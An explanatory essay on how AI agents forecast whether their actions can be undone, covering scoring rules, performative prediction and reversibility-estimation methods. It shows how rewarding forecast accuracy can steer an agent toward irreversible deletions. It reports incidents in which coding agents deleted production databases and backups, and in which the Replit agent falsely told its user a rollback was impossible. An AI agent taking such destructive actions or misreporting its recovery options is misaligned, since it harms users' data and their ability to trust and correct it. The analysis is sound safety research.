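# Self-Fulfilling Risk Forecasts in Agents That Act on Their Own Predictions

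## An agent that forecasts whether its actions can be undone

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts. Economists and sociologists have studied such forecasts for about a century, mostly in markets, elections and bank runs, where people hear a prediction and act on it. AI agents are programs built on language models that run commands, edit files and call other software, often without a person approving each step. They add a new version of the problem because the same system can make the prediction and take the action. For example, it is useful for an agent to predict the chance that somebody can undo its next action. If developers reward the agent for getting that number right, it can earn the reward either by stating a more accurate number or by acting so that the outcome matches its forecast.

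In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wrongly predicted that its action could not be undone. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent when it deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to Lemkin's posts, which appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was "impossible in this case" because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but the rollback worked. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses.

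If Lemkin had kept believing the agent's forecast that the database could not be restored, and had rebuilt it from scratch, the old data would have stayed lost. Anyone who later checked the agent's record would have marked the forecast as correct. The case is a limited example because the agent made the forecast after the deletion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Replit rewarded its agent for accurate forecasts.

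Developers want an agent to forecast whether an action can be undone before it acts, because an agent that works for hours cannot wait for approval at every command. It needs a rule for when to go ahead, take a backup first, ask a person or stop. If the forecast is a probability, the rule can compare the expected loss with the cost of a backup. Suppose a lost folder would cost $2,000 to rebuild and a fresh backup costs $250 in storage and delay. If the chance of restoring the folder is 0.6, deleting it without a backup carries an expected loss of 0.4 × $2,000 = $800, so the backup is worth taking. If the agent wrongly states 0.9, the expected loss comes out at $200 and the rule skips the backup.

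Hard limits are the obvious alternative to forecasts. After the Lemkin case, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode, none of which needs a forecast. A forecast adds little where such limits cover the action, but they do not cover every action. At PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, an agent deleted the production database together with its backups in one call to the hosting provider, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. A rule that only required a backup to exist would have allowed that call, while a good forecast would have taken into account where the backup was stored.

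### The disk-space example

An agent on a company server might need to free 200 gigabytes because the disk is almost full. The quickest way is to delete a folder of old customer exports. A backup store should hold a second copy, but nobody has tried to restore anything from it for a year. The agent has two other options. It could move the folder to slower storage, which would take all night but which anyone could reverse in the morning. It could also wipe the folder along with every copy and snapshot, which would free the most space but be permanent.

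An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state within a stated time and with a stated amount of work. For the server, we set the limits at 24 hours and one hour of an engineer's work. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, so the same deletion might count as reversible with a one-week limit but not with a one-day limit. Recovery can also be partial, so whoever keeps the record has to decide in advance how much counts as restored. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent mistook a live database for a test one and that the backups saved only part of the data.

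The true chance that the plain deletion is reversible, p, depends mostly on the untested store, and such stores do fail. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, and the editors had to recut everything from raw footage because the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor". We assume p is 0.6 for the server.

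### One decision, step by step

The agent first inspects the folder and the backup settings, draws on whatever it has learned from earlier deletions, and states a probability q that the deletion will be reversible. The forecast has not yet affected anything at this point.

When the agent then chooses an action, its forecast can affect what happens for the first time. A rule may block every action with a forecast below 0.5, or the agent may decide against the deletion because its own forecast is low. Either way, nobody finds out whether the deletion could have been undone. Worse, if the agent's reward depends on the accuracy of its forecasts, actions with easily predicted results become more attractive.

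An agent can delete a folder by sending the files to a recycle area, copying them elsewhere before erasing them, or erasing them outright, and each method has its own probability p that the deletion can be undone. After making its forecast, the agent can make a 0.9 accurate by choosing a method that is easy to undo, or a 0.1 accurate by choosing one that is hard to undo.

Several hours may pass between the deletion and the check, and what the agent does in that time also affects the result. It can keep a leftover copy or overwrite it, and it can search the backup store thoroughly or give up after one command. Other people can affect the result too. For example, an administrator who reads a forecast of 0.05 may decide the old backups are useless and clear the store.

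After that, someone records the label, y, which is 1 if the action was undone or shown to be undoable and 0 if not. A forecast can distort this record without changing any files. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* uses a school example to distinguish changing an outcome from changing only how it is recorded. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, from which the pupil learns more, or may grade the same exam more generously. As with the generous grading, an engineer who trusts a forecast of 0.05 might skip the test restore and enter a 0. Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The AI-generated text of the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss" for the Replit case, although Lemkin got the data back.

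The training update closes the loop. The developer's software works out a score S from q and y and adds it to the agent's other rewards:

total reward = task reward + λS + wy

The forecast weight λ sets how much forecast accuracy counts towards the reward. The direct reversibility reward w is given for reversible actions, whatever the agent forecast, and a developer may set it to zero. Training then adjusts the model towards whatever received more reward. If one model produces both the forecasts and the actions, training changes both, so a reward meant to improve the forecasts can also change how the agent acts. The adjusted model also produces the data for the next round, and training may settle on a performatively stable forecast, one that stays the same when the model is retrained on the results it produces.

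*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to predict well in such a loop: learning, which means fitting the world as it currently is, and steering, which means moving the world to a state where the predictions fit better. The field is also called performative prediction, a term that covers any prediction that changes the chance of the thing predicted.

### What an honest forecast costs

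A case without feedback makes the effect of feedback easier to see. Suppose the deletion will go ahead whatever the agent forecasts, and an engineer who never sees q attempts the restore the next morning. The developer needs a reward that makes honest forecasting the agent's best policy. A proper scoring rule does this because its expected value is highest when the agent states the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

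The best-known example comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were "playing the system" and wanted a scheme that would influence them "in no undesirable way". For a yes-or-no label, the Brier score subtracts the squared gap between the forecast q and the label y, (q − y)². When the true chance is 0.6, an honest forecast and an inflated one compare as follows:

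| Forecast q | Penalty if restored (y = 1) | Penalty if not restored (y = 0) | Average penalty at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The inflated forecast does better six times in ten and still loses on average, because its failures cost so much. In general the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent controls only the first term on the right, and brings it to zero by stating q = p. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and label instead of its square, the agent would do best by exaggerating. Its average penalty would be 0.48 for the honest forecast of 0.6, 0.42 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.40 for a forecast of 1.

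Forecasts are calibrated when events given probability q happen a fraction q of the time. Brier's paper includes an early check of this on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave a probability between 0.8 and 1, it rained only half the time. But calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose half of an agent's deletions have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. An agent that always states 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of 0.24. An agent that tells the two kinds apart is also calibrated, but its average penalty is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the standard split of the average Brier penalty into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is zero for both agents, so their penalties differ only in refinement.

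A forecaster who reports the true probability p still has an average squared penalty of p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Brier's figures are twice as large because he added the penalties for rain and for no rain, so a constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42 when it rained on three days in ten. Statisticians call the average penalty of a correct forecast its entropy, and *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) treats it as a measure of how random the outcome is. The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) list alongside Brier's in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, also gives a correct forecast no penalty when the outcome is certain and the largest average penalty when it is a coin toss.

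A weather forecaster can't control the weather and so has to accept an expected penalty of p(1 − p), but an agent that picks its own actions also picks its own p. On the server, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24 for the plain deletion and zero for moving the folder to slower storage. The penalty is also zero for wiping every copy, since the agent can forecast a probability of 0 that the action can be undone and be certain of being right.

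### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The proof that an honest forecast gets the best expected score assumes that p, the chance of the outcome, stays fixed as the forecast q varies. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* and let p depend on q. A higher forecast can then make the outcome either more or less likely.

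The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that provokes the behaviour which makes it true. His example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) was a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast provokes behaviour that makes it false. School districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can help them, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses this as an example of an effect that the forecaster intends. An agent's warning that a deletion is probably permanent can work the same way if it prompts somebody to make a backup. The warning then looks wrong in the record, although it prompted the backup that made the deletion reversible.

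A forecast can be accurate even if raising it makes the predicted outcome less likely. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Suppose the administrator takes more care when the forecast q is lower, so that the chance of restoring the folder is 0.95 − 0.5q. A forecast of 0.1 raises the chance to 0.9, and a forecast of 0.9 lowers it to 0.5, but a forecast of about 0.63 produces a chance of about 0.63. If the response jumps at a threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if the administrator makes a backup only when q is below 0.7, and the chance is 0.95 with the backup and 0.6 without it, no forecast matches the chance it produces.

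A forecast that is accurate once its own effects are counted is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues also call it self-fulfilling, which is broader than Merton's usage because the forecast need not start out false. A situation can have several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. The server case can have two fixed points. If the agent states a 0.6 probability of recovery, an engineer tries the backup store and recovers the folder with probability 0.6. If the agent states 0 and the engineer believes it, nobody tries, and the folder stays lost. Both forecasts are accurate, but the agent's average penalty under the Brier score is 0.24 for the first and zero for the second.

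## How agents learn to estimate reversibility

The agent on the server needs a way to estimate the probability that a deletion is reversible. Most available methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in that field wanted to keep robots and game-playing programs from getting stuck. These methods estimate reversibility from a log of what an agent did and what happened next. For software agents, several groups in 2026 instead listed by hand which tools have effects that someone can undo.

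A rulebook describes whether a deleted folder can be restored, while an agent's log records whether the agent restored it. Whether anyone could restore the folder depends on the server and its backups, but the outcome in the log also depends on whether the agent tried and how well. A forecast trained on the agent's own log therefore reflects the agent's habits as well as the state of the backups.

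### Reversible in principle, restored in practice

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, gave a definition for each. Both use the idea of a policy π, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. The degree of reversibility under that policy, φ_π,K(s, a), is the chance that the agent gets back to s within K steps. The degree of reversibility in principle is the best that any policy could manage:

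φ_K(s, a) = sup_π φ_π,K(s, a)

Here "sup" means the highest value that any policy reaches or approaches. Without a time limit, an action counts as reversible if this value is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. In a deterministic environment, those are the only possible values.

On the server, s is the state with the folder in place and K is the 24-hour limit. If the best possible restore attempt works six times in ten, then φ_K is 0.6, the same as p. An agent that makes such an attempt after half of its deletions has a φ_π,K of 0.3, and an agent that never makes one has a φ_π,K of 0. An agent's long-run success rate can be anywhere from 0 to φ_K.

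This definition limits the time but not the cost. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, added a budget and separated actions that may be reversible from actions that a plan is sure to reverse. In their example, a shopping agent puts an item in a cart, and undoing that always costs one unit. If the agent places the order and the item ships, getting back to a full cart costs at least 12 units (10 for the return, 1 for a new search and 1 for adding the item again). But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, forcing another search, so no finite budget guarantees success. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking such an action. Their calculation needs a complete model of every action and its possible outcomes, which nobody has for a typical company server.

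### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility without such a model. They trained a neural network on a simpler task, predicting which of two shuffled snapshots from the same run came first. In Turf, one of their test worlds, grass turns brown when the agent steps on it and never recovers, so green always comes before brown. If the network predicts the order of two snapshots with very high confidence, the method treats the change between them as irreversible.

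To connect this to the definitions, they used a quantity called empirical reversibility, φ̄_π(s, a). This is the chance that the old state s turns up after the new state, in runs that contain both. It is close to 0 if the agent never goes back. If the agent keeps moving back and forth between the two states, each comes first about equally often and the value is about 0.5. Their main theorem is

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2

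So if the true empirical reversibility is 0.05, the agent's chance of returning is at most 0.1. This bound only concerns the policy that produced the runs. To say anything about reversibility in principle, they had to assume that the agent takes every action in every state with a probability of more than some number ρ. Then

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ (ρ^K / 2) × φ_K(s, a)

The guarantee becomes very weak when the way back is long. An agent that picks one of four moves at random a tenth of the time has a ρ of 0.025. To rule out a way back of three steps, φ̄ would have to be below 0.025³/2, or about 8 in a million. One position in the paper, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, takes at least 17 moves to reverse, which lowers the threshold to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. No network can estimate a probability that finely, so in practice the method depends on the agent finding the way back often enough for it to show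 up in the data.

They used the estimates in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when a step looks hard to reverse, but the agent can still take that step if the task reward is large enough. Reversibility-aware control filters out any proposed action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and draws another.

The penalty and the filter both worked well in small simulated worlds. With the penalty and no other reward, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps. Adding the penalty visibly improved a standard Sokoban agent, which then consistently solved all 1,000 test levels. In Turf, the filter kept an agent from stepping on any grass throughout training, although the agent learned more slowly. In a longer version of the pole task, with up to 50,000 steps, even an agent that moved at random kept the pole up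 almost indefinitely when the filter screened its moves. Two conventionally trained agents lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

These worlds suit the method because agents in them try many moves at random, including ones that undo earlier moves. If an agent always visits one state before another out of habit, the network may learn the habit and classify the step as irreversible even if it can be undone. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They rely on the agent's policy changing as it learns, and on a training bonus that keeps its behaviour from becoming too predictable. The method is much harder to apply to a software agent on a company server, because nobody wants that agent to restore folders at random.

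*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) points out another gap. When a robot has knocked an object onto the floor, out of reach, the object lies still, so successive snapshots are identical and their order carries no information. The network therefore treats an object lost on the floor the same as one resting safely on the table.

### Counting returns

A more direct approach is to count how often the agent gets back. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a table with an entry Φ(s, a) for each state and action. When the agent takes an action, the program adds the starting state to a waiting list with a deadline K steps ahead. If the agent comes back to that state before the deadline, the program records a label y of 1, and if the deadline passes first it records 0. It then moves the table entry a small step α towards the label:

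Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

If the agent's behaviour stays the same and it visits the state often enough, the entry settles at φ_π,K, the rate at which the agent itself returns within K steps. Sorstkins and colleagues criticised the ordering method because an agent that rarely varies its behaviour can make reversible steps look irreversible. Their table doesn't use the neural network, but it has the same weakness.

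The program uses the table to reduce the agent's reward by c(1 − Φ), where c sets the size of the penalty. It also rolls the agent back to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

They tested the whole system on two standard toy problems, with 100,000 episodes per agent. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and a fall deducts 100 points and sends it back to the start. The system cut falls from 2.2 per episode to 0.004 and improved the average score by 55%, from −400 to −180. In Taxi, the agent picks up and drops off a passenger. The system cut illegal pick-ups and drop-offs from 110 per episode to 0.07 and improved the average score by 66%.

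The improvement came from the rollback and not from the reversibility estimates. Sorstkins and colleagues ran versions with some of the parts removed:

| Version | Cliff Walking score | Falls per episode | Taxi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility table only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 |
| Full system | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 |

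The agent did worse with the table alone than with no reversibility estimate, and adding the table to the rollback also lowered scores slightly. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to harmless loops and resets, which confuse the estimates. In Cliff Walking, for example, an agent that falls from the start square loses 100 points and goes right back to that square, so a table that only counts returns to a state can make the fall look easy to undo.

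In Taxi, the full system used about 111 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took. This suggests the agent kept making the same mistakes and the rollbacks cancelled them. A simulator can always return the agent to its previous state, but on a real server the agent is supposed to forecast whether anyone can do that.

### An agent that never tries

Suppose someone has repaired the server's backup store, so any deleted folder can now be restored within ten minutes of a request. The agent deletes 300 folders over several months and never requests a restore. A day after each deletion, the logging software records a 0 because the folder is still missing. An engineer who tested the backups independently would have recorded a 1 for all 300 deletions.

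With the update rule from *Learning to Undo* and an α of 0.01, an estimate that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.33 after 100 deletions and to 0.04 after 300. The ordering method makes the same error, because in every log the state with the folder comes before the state without it. Yet a forecast near 0 is calibrated against these labels, and its Brier penalty is almost zero. If the developer retrains the agent on them, its low forecast and its habit of not trying to undo deletions can keep reinforcing each other.

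The forecast is also correct about whether this agent will bring the folder back, but it misleads anyone who uses it to judge whether the folder can be brought back. Under the backup rule from the first section, a forecast near 0 would make the agent create a fresh backup before every deletion, even though the old store works perfectly. A person who believed the forecast might rebuild by hand a folder they could have restored in ten minutes.

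A forecaster can also overestimate reversibility. Suppose its training logs come from an agent that had administrator access to the backup store and restored everything it deleted. The developer then gives the forecaster to an agent without that access. The forecaster will rate deletions as highly reversible, but the new agent cannot restore what it deletes.

Recording whether the agent tried would help, but not enough. Take the mix of deletions from the first section, half with a 0.9 chance of restoration and half with 0.3. For every 100 deletions, four agents would on average produce these records:

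| What the agent does | Attempts | Folders restored | Restored per deletion | Restored per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tries half the time, at random | 50 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tries only the likely cases | 50 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Never tries | 0 | 0 | 0 | unknown |

If the agent chooses at random which deletions to try to reverse, dividing successful restores by attempts correctly estimates reversibility. But a sensible agent tries when it expects to succeed, so successes per deletion give too low an estimate and successes per attempt give too high a one. Both rates also depend on how well the agent carries out a restore.

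### Practising the way back, or asking for help

One remedy is to make restoring the starting state part of the agent's job. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained a reset policy to do this, alongside the ordinary policy that does the work. The reset policy learns a value for each action, which estimates how well it could return to the starting state afterwards. The program checks this value before the ordinary policy takes an action. If the value is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.

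Using a reset policy solves the problem of an agent that never tries to return, because the reset policy is always trying to do so. But the value still measures only what this particular policy can do. Early in training, the policy may fail to return from places that a better one could leave easily, and the program will then block actions that are reversible in principle.

Another remedy is to get the labels from a supervisor. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the supervisor can say whether the agent could still get back from a given state, whether or not it ever did. Asking about every state would take far too much work, but an agent that gets stuck stays stuck until somebody helps. Each run therefore has at most one point where the agent gets stuck, and the program can find it by binary search, which takes about 17 questions for a run of 100,000 steps.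 The program trains a classifier on the answers, penalises the agent for entering states from which it can't return, and calls for help when the classifier puts the chance of getting back below 0.5.

In a simulated maze, the supervisor answered about 3,260 questions to label 200,000 states. In two robot tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agents asked for help about 80 and 124 times, or roughly once every 25,000 steps, far less often than with *Leave no Trace* or the ordering method. But in the maze, the classifier marked everything except the route to the goal as a trap, including areas the agent could have left freely. The supervisor's labels were correct, but the classifier had labels only for states the agent had visited. Xie and colleagues note that this mistake helped the agent with its task by leaving it less of the maze to explore. The same mistake would be serious in a forecaster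 meant to predict which actions can be undone.

Shaik and Venkataraman later tested *Leave no Trace*, *Learning to Undo* and several similar methods on harder simulated tasks, which contained a trap that they could enlarge. They labeled each state reversible or irreversible by having the simulator search for a way out, so the labels did not depend on the agent being tested. As the trap grew, more runs ended with the agent permanently stuck. When they weakened the trap so that the agent could escape, and changed nothing else, agents using these methods never got stuck. A learned way back cannot help an agent in a state that no policy can leave, so the agent has to estimate reversibility correctly before it enters. Even these labels depend somewhat on how thoroughly the simulator searches, because a state is labeled irreversible when the search finds no way out, and a search can miss one.

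### Rating software tools by rule

Designers can use fixed rules to rate how reversible a deletion is, without observing what any agent does afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but the agent can make up for them at some cost, such as paying a fee to cancel a booking. Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy.

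They used the classes to help an agent cope when a user changes the request halfway through. Their program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and is not exactly reversible, goes back to just before it, compensates where necessary, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, it produced work of about the same quality as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). It discarded fewer than one completed step per run, compared with more than eleven when starting again. The classes are therefore useful if they are right, but the experiment could not test that, because the tools were simulated and each came with its class attached. The paper's examples suggest that sorting actions into classes is hard. The paper lists deleting a file as the exact inverse of creating one, but deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible.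 The same command can therefore fall into either class, depending on what is in the backup store.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates the reversibility of 536 real tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Each tool gets the class of its most serious possible effect, unless a rule covers a narrower use of it, and any tool the program does not recognise counts as irreversible. The ratings also depend on who has to do the restoring. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state and permission to write it back without another person's help, and if nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. If only an engineer can open the backup store, a deletion is "hard to recover" for the agent, however good the backups are.

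They then tried to reverse the effects of a few tools, with two test files or databases for each scenario:

| Class | Meaning | Tool tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Database read | Nothing changed |
| R1 | Restorable | Commit in Git, which stores versions of code | Undo worked, except during an unfinished merge |
| R2 | Compensable | Creating a database table | Removing the table worked, but one type left an empty internal table behind |
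| R3 | Hard to recover | Git reset, which clears the changes marked for the next commit | Marking the file again worked, unless only part of its changes had been marked |
| R4 | Irreversible | Database write | Writing back the saved values worked |

The rating in the bottom row was too pessimistic because the system had saved the old values, while the rating for the Git commit was too optimistic. Reversibility was harder to judge when other people's work was involved. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original exactly but erased the colleague's edit. A check that only compares the file with its earlier state would still record a 1. For closing a browser tab, the rating depended on the browser. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

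There is little evidence that the registry as a whole is accurate. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and gave ratings for 148. Only 75 matched the registry, and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this is not independent agreement. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows them. On recorded agent runs, a guard built on the ratings would have stopped all 29 attack actions that Waghmare and Sufi could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that requires confirmation before every write. The whole difference came from treating web reading as a way for data to leak out, so it is weak evidence that the reversibility ratings are correct.

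*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score between 0 and 1, whereas these two systems assign a class. A person writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed: exactly, under some condition, at a loss, or not at all. Effects are irreversible if the tool uses something up or if they reach the outside world. Before each action that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, checks any conditions against the current state of the database, and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8.

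The program never carries out the undo steps, so the experiments don't show whether they work. Kang and colleagues measured how well agents completed simulated customer-service tasks with and without the check. The average result improved in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type, mostly for weaker models handling airline bookings. The largest model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop tasks, where the check often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have asked for.

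Another of their tests makes it hard to attribute even the airline gains to reversibility. They cut the rulebook down to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the program blocked nearly every change, yet the gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rulebook. For a weak model, blocking changes may account for the whole gain.

*POLAR*'s score is also less of a forecast than it looks. A score of 0.855 means that a person gave the undo step a weight and reduced it for the expected loss. It does not mean that the step works 85.5% of the time, and the program does not correct the score if the step works less often. To estimate the probability that the folder on the server can be restored, someone still has to attempt restores and count how many succeed.

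## Why a reward for accurate forecasts favours predictable actions

Suppose the agent on the server knows the true chance p of the outcome it forecasts for each action it could take. Rewarding it for accurate forecasts will still change what it does, because it can lower its average penalty of p(1 − p) by choosing an action for which p is closer to 0 or 1.

Write v for the task value of an action, meaning the reward the agent expects for the task itself. With the Brier score as S, the expected total reward for taking an action and forecasting q is

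v − λ(q − p)² − λp(1 − p) + wp

The agent still does best by stating q = p, which leaves

v − λp(1 − p) + wp

and the agent takes the action for which this is highest. Its forecast is honest, and the distortion is all in the choice of action. If w is zero, the formula treats an action that anyone can certainly undo exactly like one that nobody can undo, and marks down everything in between.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which a forecaster gains by steering other people towards a predictable outcome. If traffic on Route A is hard to predict, the forecaster can falsely predict a terrible jam there. Drivers then switch to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and nobody checks the forecast for Route A. An agent that picks its own actions can get the same benefit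 without lying, by taking Route B itself.

Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which implies that under any such rule an honest forecaster's average score is a strictly convex function of p, meaning that the curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The score at p = 0.6 is therefore lower than a weighted average of the scores at 0 and 1, so at least one of those two scores must be higher than the score at 0.6. A developer can choose which end scores highest by tilting the curve, but can't make it straight, because then every forecast would get the same average score at any given p and the agent would have no reason to state the true one.

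### Three ways to free the disk

A variant of the disk-space task gives the agent three options. It can move the folder to an untested archive store, delete it permanently, or copy it to a store that is known to work and then delete the original. Moving is the quickest and copying the slowest, and quicker options have higher task values.

| Action | v | p | λ = 0, w = 0 | λ = 1, w = 0 | λ = 0, w = 0.3 | λ = 1, w = 0.3 |
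|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to untested store | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Delete permanently | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Copy first | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With no forecast reward, the agent moves the folder, which leaves a 60% chance of recovering it. With λ = 1, the uncertainty of that option lowers its score by 0.24, so the agent permanently deletes the folder instead. The agent switches at a λ of about 0.42, where 0.80 − 0.24λ = 0.70. Above that value, it always deletes the customer exports and always forecasts the outcome correctly.

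Adding a direct reward of 0.3 for reversibility reverses the effect of the forecast reward, which had led the agent to delete the folder permanently. The agent still moves the folder when there is no forecast reward, but once λ passes 1/3 it switches to copying, the safest option.

The forecast weight pushes the agent away from intermediate probabilities, but it doesn't affect the choice between deleting and copying, because both outcomes are certain and so carry no penalty. The other reward determines that choice by whether it makes 0.60 + w greater than 0.70, so any w above 0.1 would have been enough.

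### How much the forecast reward can cost

The damage to the task has a limit. Let v* and p* belong to the action with the highest task value, and let v and p belong to the action the agent takes. With w at zero, the agent would not have taken its action unless

v − λp(1 − p) ≥ v* − λp*(1 − p*)

Rearranging gives

v* − v ≤ λ[p*(1 − p*) − p(1 − p)] ≤ λ/4

because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4 or less than 0. On the server the agent gives up 0.10 at λ = 1, well inside the limit of 0.25. With a positive w the same bound applies to v + wp.

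A small enough forecast reward therefore doesn't change which action the agent chooses. If the best action beats the next best by a gap Δ, the agent still chooses it for any λ below 4Δ. In the server example, the gap is 0.10, so any λ below 0.40 is safe, and the agent actually switches at 0.42. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version for a forecaster who advises somebody else. Their result covers every proper score between 0 and 1 and allows a weight equal to a lower bound on the gap between any two actions. In practice, however, an agent working for hours will face many near-ties, where even a tiny λ determines which action it takes.

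The bound also covers only losses included in the reward, so the real loss can exceed it. Suppose losing the folder does 0.5 of damage that the developer left out of the task value. The true values are then 0.60 for moving, 0.20 for deleting and 0.60 for copying. At λ = 1 the agent still deletes, and the real loss is 0.40, more than λ/4. Such omissions are likely with irreversible actions, because developers who could include the full damage from a lost folder in the reward would have less need of the forecast.

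### When a better chance of recovery lowers the reward

Hold the task value fixed and look at how the rest of the reward changes with p. It equals

wp − λp(1 − p) = (w − λ)p + λp²

The reward's slope is w − λ + 2λp, which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals w − λ. So the reward never falls as p rises if and only if w is at least λ. If w is smaller, the reward falls until p reaches (λ − w)/(2λ) and then rises.

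The server example had w = 0.3 and λ = 1, which breaks this condition, and the agent chose well only because of the options it happened to have. With those weights, the reward falls as p rises from 0 to 0.35, and an option earns more than a certainly irreversible one of the same task value only if its p is above 0.7. Suppose the agent can delete the folder permanently for a task value of 0.70, or move it to an unreliable store for a task value of 0.75 and a 0.35 chance of recovery. The store is better on both task value and recoverability, but it earns 0.75 + 0.105 − 0.2275 = 0.6275, while deletion earns 0.70, so the agent deletes the folder.

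Setting w equal to λ prevents this, because the reward becomes v + λp². However, the agent still does not value reversibility correctly in every case. A 0.6 chance of recovery adds 0.36λ to the reward, whereas the direct reward alone would add 0.6λ, so the agent may give up a fair chance of recovery for a modest gain on the task.

A similar problem arises in prediction markets. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may let someone profit from sabotaging the release. They work out which proper scoring rules never reward such actions, and show that with n forecasters, a scheme with this safeguard has a worst-case cost on the order of n times that of a scheme without it. A developer rewards its agent with signals instead of money, so the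 expense matters less, but a large w will make the agent copy folders that nobody wants back.

The logarithmic score has no safe weight of this kind. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that it is the negative of the loss used to train large language models. For an honest forecaster, the slope of the combined reward is

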